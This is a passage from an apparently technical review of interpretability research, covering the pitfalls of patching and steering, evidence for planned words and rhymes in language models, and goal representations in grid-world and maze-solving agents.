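A patch can mislead in a less obvious way, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in 2023. Suppose that direction $d$ varies with the concept but no later layer reads it, and that a perpendicular direction $e$ can affect the output but has the same value in all the texts in question. A researcher looking for the concept might settle on a direction halfway between them, $v = (d+e)/\sqrt{2}$. If the activations in two runs contain amounts $x_1$ and $x_2$ of $d$, patching along $v$ from the second run into the first gives

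$$h_1 + v\,v^\top(h_2 - h_1) = h_1 + \frac{x_2 - x_1}{2}\,(d + e)$$

The patch changes the amount of $e$, so the output changes. In normal operation $d$ has no effect and $e$ never changes, so the result wrongly suggests that the model uses $v$ to represent the concept. Patching the whole activation would expose the mistake in this example. The two runs differ only in $d$, so the output would stay the same.

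### When removing a concept changes nothing

A lack of effect is just as hard to interpret, since the model may have another route to the same information, as Hochman and colleagues found for factual recall. Kwon removed the late attention heads of Qwen2.5-3B one at a time to find one responsible for the unwanted feedback. The best removal improved one reply out of sixteen, and so did removing an early head chosen as a control. The behaviour seems to depend on many components together, so testing heads individually could not have found its cause.

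Clamping, which means changing one part of an activation while holding another at its original value, helps to tell such routes apart. Gurnee and colleagues used it on the two-step factual prompts described earlier, and on a task in which they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. In the naming task, swapping the J-space part of the concept vector put the new item among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a swap of the remainder scaled to the same size. When the team held the relevant J-lens coordinates fixed at every position and layer, the 5% fell to zero, so the remainder had worked only by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

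### Comparing with random changes

Any large enough push to an activation will change something, so a steering result needs a comparison with random directions of the same length. Kwon steered models towards evaluation and towards recognition, and counted how many of 24 replies offered feedback each time. For Qwen2.5-3B the counts were 17 and 3, a difference of 14, while the largest difference for any of 48 random directions was 13. For Qwen2.5-7B the learned direction produced a difference of 16, and the largest for a random direction was 15. The learned direction therefore had the largest effect in both models, and the p-value of 0.02 is the lowest possible with 48 random directions, but the margin over the best random direction was one reply in each model. Most random directions produced much smaller differences.

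A second pair of intents, wanting support with a difficulty and wanting help in solving it, failed this test. Probes identified the user's intent from the context with 71% to 86% accuracy, so the information was present. Steering with the learned direction produced differences of 6 and 11 in two models, which might have looked like a modest success, but random directions reached 19 and 16.

Beating a random direction doesn't establish that the learned direction represents the user's intent. In Kwon's main experiment, steering towards recognition raised the share of replies that respected that intent from 65% to 98% in Qwen2.5-3B. The same steering also cut feedback for users who had explicitly asked for it, from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in the other. In Llama-3.1-8B it fell less, from 68% to 42%. Kwon argues that the direction isn't just a switch for feedback, because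 it is nearly at right angles to a direction fitted to the feedback behaviour, but admits that this second direction is a noisy estimate. In the Qwen models, at least, the results are about what a feedback switch would produce.

Claims about attention heads need the same two comparisons. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested the five heads, out of 144, whose removal most harmed a model's performance on a copying task. On new examples, their average effect was 0.412 nats (a unit of log-probability), against 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random selections had as large an effect. To check whether the heads were specific to copying, the researchers subtracted the effect of the same removal on arithmetic. That left 0.139, which is within the middle 90% of values for random heads (−0.130 to 0.163). The five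 heads clearly matter to the model, but it would be premature to call them copying heads. Four of them are in the first two layers, whose output most tasks probably depend on.

### Moving a state into another prompt

Researchers who say that a state represents a task or a plan usually mean that its role extends beyond a single prompt. For example, if an attention head's output represents "pick the largest", moving it into a prompt that asks for the smallest number should push the model towards the largest one. A 2026 experiment applied this transfer test to attention heads in three open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, each with seven or eight billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparing numbers, classifying numbers as odd or prime, ordering dates, and adding or subtracting times.

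The heads first had to pass three easier checks. Removing them had to harm one kind of task more than the others (necessity). A simple classifier had to read task information from their activations (encoding). After the removal, putting the original activations back on the prompt's tokens had to repair most of the damage (restoration). A head that passes all three looks very much like where the model stores the task it has been given.

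In all eight representative cases that passed these checks, the transfer failed. One head in Llama was necessary for comparing numbers, and restoring it repaired about 95% of the damage. Yet moving its activations between prompts that asked for opposite comparisons made the source prompt's answer slightly less likely. In Qwen, moving the activations of a head involved in time calculations raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.21, but activations from a prompt that asked for the same calculation as the target raised it by 1.34. The patch was carrying over something about the source prompt in general, which the researchers would have mistaken for the calculation without the same-calculation control.

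A head can pass the first three checks without storing a task. For example, it might keep the numbers in the prompt available to later layers, or supply something that is useful only in combination with the outputs of other heads in the same run. Restoration can't rule out either possibility, because it puts the activations back into the context they came from.

The transfers may have failed because the method can't move a portable representation of the task, even if the models have one. The researchers checked this with a vector already known to carry a task. When the prompt left the task open, adding the vector raised Qwen's success rate on comparisons from 26.7% to 80%. When the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, the same vector had no effect. Most of the failed transfers also had to overcome an explicit request, so they may reflect the difficulty of overriding a prompt as much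 as the properties of the heads. In one of three small models that the team trained for the purpose, an intervention did override the request, raising the rate of the intended answer from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two models learned the task equally well but didn't form such a strong, compact state, so a model can perform a task perfectly without having a single state that researchers can transfer.

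## Planned words in text generation

Planned words are the easiest kind of plan to study, because researchers can compare a suspected plan with what the model then writes. Early experiments only tried to predict upcoming words from activations. Pal and colleagues (2023) used a method they called the future lens to show that a single activation contains some information about tokens several positions ahead. Dong and colleagues (2025) asked models to write stories and trained probes on the activations at the prompt. The probes could predict attributes of the unwritten text, such as which animal would appear, which the researchers took as evidence of planning.

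Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that this standard is too easy to meet. A model that always printed 0, 2, 4, 6, ... would pass because a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though printing the sequence takes no planning. Similarly, if a story opens at a pond, a probe that detects the pond can predict that the animal will be a frog, whether or not the model has planned that word.

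In a repeat of the animal experiment, researchers gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. For Llama-3 8B, probes at the last token of the prompt identified which of four animals would appear with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. To test whether the activations at that token determined the animal, the researchers replaced all of them with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of stories, and the original animal still appeared in most. The activations the probe read therefore had little effect on which animal appeared, though the model may still have chosen the animal early and stored the choice on other tokens.

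In ordinary text, activations often contain little decodable information about later words. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on three open models and found that they predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen define planning by what a state causes. In forward planning, a state that represents a word or concept causes the model to output it at some point after the next token. In backward planning, the same state also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. They count a model as planning only if one state does both.

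Their example of a state that only partly qualifies as a plan comes from the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". At the token "Texas", a model may already have *Austin* active, and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the next token is "is", which would be the same for any capital. *Austin* is a recalled fact that the model uses later, and it doesn't influence the word leading up to it. This case is easily mistaken for a plan because the concept is readable before the word appears and causes the word to appear.

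In 2024, Wu, Morris and Levine distinguished two reasons why a model's computation at one token might help with later tokens. The model might compute something because later tokens will need it, which they called pre-caching, or the information that helps with the next token might also turn out to be useful later, which they called breadcrumbs. To separate the two, they trained models so that the computation at one position got no credit for helping later positions. Their results for language models favoured breadcrumbs, although pre-caching increased with model size.

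Pre-caching and planning are different. A representation of *Austin* at the token "Texas" doesn't help the model predict "is", so it looks like pre-caching, but it isn't backward planning. After "She works as", a representation of *accountant* helps the model choose "an" as the next token. Training could produce that representation without any pressure to prepare for later tokens, and it would still meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. Wu and colleagues were explaining why training produces a state, not what the state does once it exists.

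### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen ran an experiment similar to the hypothetical article experiment in earlier sections, using five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt gave one completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", and then an unfinished one, such as "Someone who handles financial records is".

The dataset contained 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always answered "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the two articles were scored separately. All five models were right on more than 80% of the "a" cases. On the "an" cases, the two smallest models always answered "a", the 4B model did better, the 8B model did better still, and only the 14B model exceeded 80%.

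The researchers used transcoders to look for plans. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, which makes it possible to trace how one feature raises or lowers another's activation. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at "is" and met one of two further criteria. Either it directly raised the score of the planned word or its beginning, or the word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most strongly. In the 14B model, features for *accountant* fed into features that promoted "an".

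They then set a model's planning features to zero where it had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing made the correct article less likely, and boosting made it much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these occasionally did some harm, but boosting them didn't help.

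Both interventions worked almost exclusively on "an", likely because "a" is the default in English and a model needs information about the noun only when it has to depart from that default. If a researcher removes a model's plan to write "lawyer", the model will probably still write "a". A failed intervention on an "a" case is therefore no evidence that the plan was absent.

The 4B and 8B models seem to have had the right mechanism but used it unreliably. When they got an "an" case wrong, far fewer planning features were active than when they got one right. The 14B model had many active planning features whether it was right or wrong, so its remaining errors must have some other cause.

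### The direct-effect control

Boosting *accountant* could make "an" more likely without any planning. Let $d$ be the direction that a feature adds to the residual stream, $z$ its strength and $u_{\text{an}}$ the row of the unembedding for "an". Leaving normalisation aside, the feature adds

$$z\,(u_{\text{an}} \cdot d)$$

to the score for "an" directly. If the *accountant* direction happens to point partly towards "an", multiplying $z$ by five will raise that score even if no later layer does anything with the noun. Combined with a separate mechanism that promotes both articles, this overlap would be enough to produce the right answer.

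Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features again while freezing all the model's other features at their original values, so the planning features could affect the output only directly. Zeroing them did much less damage than before, and boosting them lowered the probability of the correct article about as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect therefore depended on other features, probably including those that promote "an".

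Another objection is that a model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word and be writing its first part. That is hard to rule out for articles, so the experiments also included sums such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before it gives the number. A model is much less likely to treat "is 1" as a single unit. The results were similar, with planning features for *1* affecting the verb.

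The planning features represent the word in general and also activate in text that involves no planning. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted these features in unrelated children's stories, the models often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This suggests that the features don't automatically trigger the article, though the boosting may have forced some of the words into sentences where they didn't belong.

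### Forcing the wrong word

Hanna and Ameisen also ran a test close to the forced "a" test from the section on goals. The larger models produced the expected noun in more than 80% of cases after the correct article, and the best models still produced it in 30% to 40% of cases after the wrong one, even though the result was ungrammatical. The score counted only the next token, so a model that continued "a" with "chartered accountant" would have failed despite reaching the expected noun.

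In the arithmetic version, when the researchers forced the wrong verb, the small models still produced the right number nearly every time, as in "there are 1 dog". The 14B and 32B models often changed the number to fit the verb, and tended to write "1" after "is" even when more animals were left. The small models had also failed to choose the verb that matched the number, so they presumably worked out the number from the earlier sentence and ignored the verb. A model can therefore keep the right number because it is pursuing a goal or because the mismatch has no effect on it. A forced-word test needs some evidence that the model has detected the mismatch.

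### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

An article comes only one word before its noun, so to study plans that reach further ahead, researchers have mostly used rhyming couplets, in which the first line determines the sound that the second must end on. A model could write the second line without regard to the rhyme until the last word, or it could choose the rhyming word first and write a line that leads to it.

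In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced which features had led to "rabbit" and found that features for *rabbit* and *habit* were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

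Suppressing *rabbit* there made the model write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words leading up to the final word also changed, because "like a" fits "rabbit" but not "habit". When Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "like" in the original line, they found the same *rabbit* features promoting features for comparisons. When they suppressed both candidates and added *green* from another poem, the model ended the line with "green". This replacement had an effect only at the line-break token.

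In 25 other poems, the researchers added the representation of *rabbit* or *green* and let the model write the whole line, which ended with the added word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with *green* added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The 70% figure counts only final words, so it measures only forward planning. The evidence that the model writes the rest of the line to lead up to the word comes from examples like this one. Some examples are less persuasive, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot.

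Suppressing *rabbit* is better evidence about the original plan than adding *green*, because *rabbit* was already represented before the intervention. Together with the tracing of "like", it is good evidence that the model planned both forward and backward in that couplet. It is unclear how common such planning is. Features for planned words appeared in only about half the poems examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed some plans. The model's weights are closed, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on it.

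### Rhymes in open models

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning when Qwen-3 models completed couplets. The 14B model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme, but it seemed to start most lines with little planning of how they would end. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active. These made the model attend back to the end of the first line and copy features for its sound, such as "-ayed", which then led to a word such as "laid".

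Suppressing the sound features at the end of the first line and boosting those from another couplet made the 14B model produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The intervention also changed the words in the middle of the second line, and in the larger models it changed them more than random sampling did. On its own, this result might be mistaken for backward planning.

To test whether the new words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the altered line, then had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the intervention had changed the line without making it noticeably more suitable for its new ending.

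Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, came to a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and steered them by adding a vector at a single token near the end of the first line. As Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal, they used a difference between average activations, here between first lines that rhyme with "pain" and first lines that rhyme with "sick":

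$$v = 1.5\left(\bar h_{\text{pain}} - \bar h_{\text{sick}}\right)$$

In nearly all the models, steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

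A test of backward planning removed the first line and the last word of the second, leaving text such as "And stood for years, enduring every". The model then completed the line with no indication that it was completing a rhyme. If the line had been written to end in "trick", the model should produce words that rhyme with "trick" more often than it does for lines written for other rhymes. This happened in every model tested, and steered lines led to the new rhyme nearly as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

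Maar and colleagues' test is probably the more sensitive one, because it removes the first line and the steering, leaving only the words of the second line to influence its ending. Hanna and Ameisen kept both, which gave the model strong reasons to produce a particular rhyme whatever the rest of the line said. However, the averages that Maar and colleagues used may also carry topics. Lines that end in "pain" or "rain" probably resemble each other in subject as well as in sound, and a vector that shifts a line toward sadness or wet weather will make "rain" a likelier ending without any plan to rhyme. Small open models probably do some backward planning for rhymes, but the results may overstate how much.

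Maar and colleagues also steered the answers to questions, using pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart", and shifted the choice between "an" and "a" in all 23 models. A vector that separates "an eye" from "a heart" may include the difference between the articles. That could explain why steering worked in every model, even though the smallest Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's experiment never wrote "an" unaided. Steering can't show whether the noun changed the article or the vector changed both unless the experimenters also freeze the features in between.

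### Where the rhyme is stored

The interpretation of these results depends on where the intervention works. If a researcher changes the activation at the word "fright" to resemble "fear", the model may continue as if the first line had ended in "fear". Even a model that looks for a rhyme only at the last moment would then write a different word. Changing the rhyme at the line break is more informative because a line break has no sound of its own, so the model must have added any rhyme information found there.

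Ma and Rui distinguish two kinds of evidence that a model stores a planned rhyme. An activation is compatible with planning if a probe can predict the coming rhyme from it much better than from activations at other positions. It is a causally active planning site if replacing it with the activation from a couplet with a different rhyme makes the model write that rhyme instead. They applied both tests to models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

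Probes could read the rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, even though the rhyming word came about eight tokens later on average. Patching gave a very different picture. When they replaced the activations in every layer at one position, the other couplet's rhyme appeared at these rates over 100 completions:

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
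| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break to any extent. In the other models, it could be decoded there but was not used. The line break had probably copied it from the rhyme word through attention, and later tokens then attended to the rhyme word itself.

Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time. Patching the rhyme word worked well in the lower layers but much less well from about layer 30 onwards, which is about where patching the line break started to work, peaking at 63%. This is evidence that the model normally gets the rhyme from the line break, and not only when a researcher has put one there. If later tokens were still getting the rhyme from the rhyme word, patching that word in the higher layers should have kept working, as it did in Qwen3-32B and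 Llama-3.1-70B.

They traced the transfer to five attention heads. Replacing what those heads passed from the rhyme word to the line break produced the other rhyme in 57% of completions, while doing the same with random sets of heads produced it in none. Patching any one head alone had no measurable effect. The main weakness is the sample of only five prompt pairs, which leaves a 95% interval of 48% to 78% around the peak of 63%.

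A model could plan without having a planning site at the line break. For example, it could consult the rhyme word halfway through the line and choose "sun and" because "rain" will fit. Ma and Rui counted only the final rhyme, and their prompts already supplied the first few words of the second line, so they established forward planning from the line break in Gemma-3-27B but did not test backward planning.

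Maar and colleagues had also found strong steering effects at the line break in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the effect on the examples they analysed. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually had an effect only near the end of the second line. This model seems to use the rhyme mainly for the last few words, even though it is available from the start.

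### Two definitions that disagree

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, proposed a definition that looks stricter and classifies some of these cases differently. They begin with a feature that promotes a specific future token, the goal, which they check by applying the logit lens to the feature's direction. For this to count as planning, subtracting the feature must change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the goal, and remove the goal from the output. A feature that affects the goal only immediately before the model writes it counts as improvisation.

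Under this definition, choosing "an" to go before "accountant" isn't planning, because there is no token between them that could change. Nainani and colleagues say that their criteria work at any distance, but taken literally, the criteria exclude the case for which Hanna and Ameisen have their best evidence.

Other states might pass the causal test of Nainani and colleagues and still fail Hanna and Ameisen's. Nainani and colleagues require the words in between to change, but not to become more suitable for the goal. The rhyme features in Qwen-3 changed the middle of the line and replaced the rhyme, and the new words prepared for the new ending no better than the old ones had. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard that isn't backward planning. (Features for a sound might fail the logit-lens requirement anyway, since they don't stand for one particular word.)

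The definitions also differ on when a model is planning. Suppressing *rabbit* in Claude 3.5 Haiku left "His hunger was" unchanged but changed the line from "like" onwards. Nainani and colleagues would say that the model was planning when it wrote "like" but not when it wrote "His". Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, the state at the line break is already a plan, because it affects some of the words that follow.

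Nainani and colleagues label a case "can't say" if the goal already appears in the prompt, since the feature may only reflect that earlier mention. This rule protects against mistaking salience for planning, and Hanna and Ameisen's definition has no equivalent. But it also excludes every plan to use a word that somebody has just requested.

With these criteria, Nainani and colleagues found no planning when Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for *habit* mattered only at the last word. They also analysed 60 short Python problems that the model could solve, and classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one problem, the model had to form the largest number from a list of digits. A feature just before the code promoted "sort". When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote a program that never sorted the digits and failed.

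Some of the other cases are doubtful. For a problem about tetrahedral numbers, Nainani and colleagues trace the plan to write a "2" in the formula back to a feature in the lowest layer at the word "find", near the start of the prompt. The model had not yet read what it was supposed to find, so the activation can't have represented a plan for this formula. The feature may respond to several unrelated things, as they acknowledge some of their features do. Damage to an unrelated computation can easily change several words and remove the goal, so Hanna and Ameisen's requirement that the new context suit the goal would help to exclude such cases.

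### Which models plan, and how far ahead

The evidence is strongest for short distances, and it gets thinner quickly.

| Distance | Models | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| From an article or verb to the next word | Qwen-3 14B, and less reliably 4B and 8B | Forward and backward planning, mostly through intermediate features |
| The last few words of a rhyming line | Open models from about 1B upwards | Forward influence of the rhyme; backward planning is likely but weak, especially in small models |
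| A whole rhyming line | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Forward and backward planning in some poems |
| The next sentence of a story | Llama-3 8B and Qwen-3 | Some future content is decodable, with little sign that the model uses it as a plan |

Even the short-distance result doesn't extend to every task. On a Spanish version of the article test, where the noun determines "el" or "la", Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features in Qwen-3, and changing them had little effect. They had more success with Chinese measure words, which agree with the noun that follows. Swapping the planning features of two sentences produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases, though they used only ten sentences. The models seem to learn planning separately for each kind of task, so a model that plans ahead when choosing articles may not do so when rhyming.

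For intermediate distances, Hanna and Ameisen found a few features that Qwen-3 seems to use to plan a short phrase. Steering with a feature for *night* could turn "She saw a cat and started to follow it" into "She saw a cat in the night", and steering with a feature for *dream* led to "recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of steering attempts gave coherent text that contained the word and had adapted to it.

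Training may explain why planning is so inconsistent. During pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" from the training text before it predicts "accountant", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output could put more pressure on it to plan, because it then has to continue from the words it generated.

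Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models give mixed results. Instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on Maar and colleagues' rhyming measures. In Qwen-3, however, the base models did slightly better at choosing "an", and the instruction-tuned models did much better at choosing "is". The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 Python problems on which the tuned version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version planned. Nainani and colleagues found that the base model often planned too, but towards a wrong token or two incompatible ones. They conclude that tuning refines planning that already exists. With so few problems, another possible explanation is that the ones on which the tuned version planned were harder.

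## Goals in agents that act

It is hard to change an outcome in text without also changing the words around it, as in the test with GPT-4 and the ambulance. In a maze, however, researchers can move the goal and leave everything else in place, block the route with a wall, or add a tempting object that serves no purpose. A search algorithm can work out the best response to each change, so researchers can check whether the agent's activations and moves both change to match.

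This helps to separate three claims that people easily run together when they say that an agent "has a goal".

| Claim | What to change | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| The agent represents the object | The object's position | Some activations change with it, even when the agent is heading elsewhere |
| The agent values the object | The cost of reaching it, or whether the agent already has it | The agent accepts a detour to get it, and makes none once it has it |
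| The agent has planned a route to it | Part of the route, with the object left in place | Activations for the rest of the route change in advance, and the agent still arrives |

### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B navigate square grids with walls. They gave the model the whole grid as text, with one token per cell, and asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model reasoned briefly and then moved one cell up, down, left or right.

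An agent that sees only part of a grid may wander because it is exploring or has forgotten something, which makes its goals harder to judge. When part of the grid was hidden, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, and both it and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking headed for dead ends they had already seen.

On the fully visible grids, the researchers compared each of the agent's moves with the optimal moves computed by the A* search algorithm. They varied the size from 7×7 to 15×15 and the density of walls from none to a full maze, with ten grids for each combination and ten runs per grid. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% without walls to 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent was not just following a habit such as moving towards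 one corner. Its behaviour looks like that of an agent trying to reach the goal with limited ability.

### Keys that open nothing

The researchers then added keys. In one layout, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. In a second layout, they removed the door but left the key, now useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. A third layout had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The agent collected that key in 67.3% of runs, and reached the goal less often than in the same layout without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

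The key probably attracted the agent, but it is hard to tell how strongly. Non-optimal moves were rare when there was no door, and some would have gone towards the key by chance. For the two paths, the published results don't include how often the agent took the same path when there was no key on it, which is the important comparison.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the model recalled what keys are usually for and acted on it, although this key was useless. A simpler explanation is that the prompt would have made *key* salient whatever the model had learned about games. Even when the actual grid had no door, the prompt described in detail how keys and doors work, emphasized that the agent had to pick up a key before it could open a door, and gave an example grid containing both.

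The agent's detours to collect useless keys could come from the prompt or from an association learned in training. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the agent the same instructions about an object with a made-up name. If it also collected useless "blickets" after reading that blickets open doors, the prompt alone could explain the detours. If it collected keys even when the prompt hardly mentioned them, the association from training would be the better explanation.

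Someone who saw only the agent's moves might conclude that it wanted the key, since it made a detour to get one. The test for intention that Ward and colleagues proposed would help, because it checks whether the agent still makes the detour when it is guaranteed the key. The prompt already states whether the agent is carrying a key, so researchers could set that line to "true" and leave another key on the grid. If the agent still went to fetch it, having a key was not its goal. Researchers can't yet settle the question from the activations, because the probes in this study had no category for keys.

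### Reading a map from the activations

An agent that makes a bad move may have a different goal, or it may be wrong about where things are. To find out what GPT-OSS-20B represented, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations at the last three tokens before it began to reason. These tokens belong to the fixed chat template and describe no cell, so any information about the grid there must have come from earlier tokens. The probe received an activation and a cell's coordinates, and predicted whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Its predictions for all the cells formed a map.

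A small neural network probe classified about 70% of cells correctly, while a linear probe reached at most about 39%. Arghal and colleagues report that the neural network probe recognised the goal's cell in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but its maps were blurred because it also labelled many neighbouring cells as the goal. Only 7% to 30% of the cells with that label contained the goal. The cell it rated most likely to contain the goal was, on average, less than two steps from the true position.

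The researchers then ran A* on the decoded maps. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 58% would have been optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Often two of the four moves are optimal, so a fair share of mistakes would be optimal even on an unrelated map. Over all moves, the agent's behaviour also fitted the true grid better (about 87% optimal) than the decoded map (82.5%). The decoded map is probably only a rough summary, with the model using the grid again as it reasons.

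The fit improved when the researchers considered up to ten likely positions for the agent and the goal. But if a move counts as correct when it suits any of several positions, adding positions will improve the fit of almost any map.

They also tried to change the model's move by replacing its activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else and a different move was best. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers together did, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. Patching all layers at the grid tokens is much like showing the model another grid, and patching them just before the answer is much like replacing the answer. The model clearly responds to the goal's position, but these experiments don't show that it uses the map the probe reads.

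### Decoding ten moves at once

A model can represent a map without planning its moves, so the researchers also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from the same three tokens. However, the decoder might work out the moves itself. If the activations encode that the goal is up and to the right, a capable decoder can output "up, up, right, right" even if the model has not planned those moves.

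Arghal and colleagues designed the decoder so that it would have a harder time working out the path itself. A decoder that predicts one move at a time can use each prediction to guess the next, and so build a plausible path from a single correct move. Theirs has ten output slots, one for each step, which read the activations and produce all ten moves at once. They also compared decoders with one, two and four layers, reasoning that a larger decoder should do better if it were solving the maze. The two-layer decoder did best overall.

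They measured prefix accuracy, the share of runs in which the first $N$ predicted moves $\hat a$ all match the actual moves $a$:

$$\text{prefix accuracy}(N) = P(\hat a_1 = a_1, \dots, \hat a_N = a_N)$$

The two-layer decoder correctly predicted the first move in 41.5% of cases using activations from before the reasoning, and in 66.5% using activations from after it, just before the model output its move. The later activations remained better for sequences of up to four moves, but the earlier ones were better from five moves on. At five moves, the earlier activations gave 7.3% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing at random among four options for each move ($0.25^N$ for $N$ moves).

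Random guessing is too weak a baseline, though, because agents often continue in the same direction. Suppose the agent does so 60% of the time. A decoder that got the first move right in 41.5% of cases and simply repeated it would get all of the first five right in

$$0.415 \times 0.6^4 \approx 5.4\%$$

of cases, not far below 7.3%. Predicting all the moves at once doesn't prevent this, since every slot can read the same first move. Nor does the comparison of sizes rule it out, because a larger decoder may do worse simply by overfitting 3,000 training runs. A better baseline would be the same decoder with only the positions of the agent and the goal as its input. As it stands, the study gives good evidence that the next move is decodable and weak evidence for a plan of several moves.

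Reasoning also lowered the map's overall accuracy from 75% to 60%, and the share of goal cells that the probe recognised from 83% to 56%. The researchers suggest that the model shifts away from representing its surroundings and a longer route, and towards selecting the next action. Part of the improvement for the next move may instead be recall from the context, because the model has just written out the reasoning that led to that move. After reasoning, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, yet the decoder still misses a third of the moves. The decoder's failure to find longer plans therefore doesn't show that the model has none.

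### Cheese and the top-right corner

Smaller networks that learned to play games allow more precise interventions. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner.

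The researchers examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of these channels, activations were high where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activations in those 11 channels with the ones from another maze, then checked which move the network preferred at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The replacement changed the preferred move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

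Setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the path to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese redirected the network more effectively than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also track it.

These channels clearly represent where the cheese is, and the network uses them, but this doesn't show how strongly the cheese influences where it goes. It sometimes didn't go to the edited location, just as it sometimes didn't go to real cheese. Three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would go to the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, so the network seems more likely to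 go to cheese that is close in a straight line, even if the path there is long.

In another intervention, Mini and colleagues used a "cheese vector", which they computed by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the vector represented how much the network valued cheese, adding it should have made the network more likely to go there. More likely, the vector represents the presence of cheese at a particular place, and subtracting it stops the network from detecting the cheese. In many mazes, the network did behave as if it no longer perceived the cheese. So when removing a representation stops an agent from pursuing an object, the agent may have stopped perceiving the object without valuing it any less.

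### Look-ahead in a chess network

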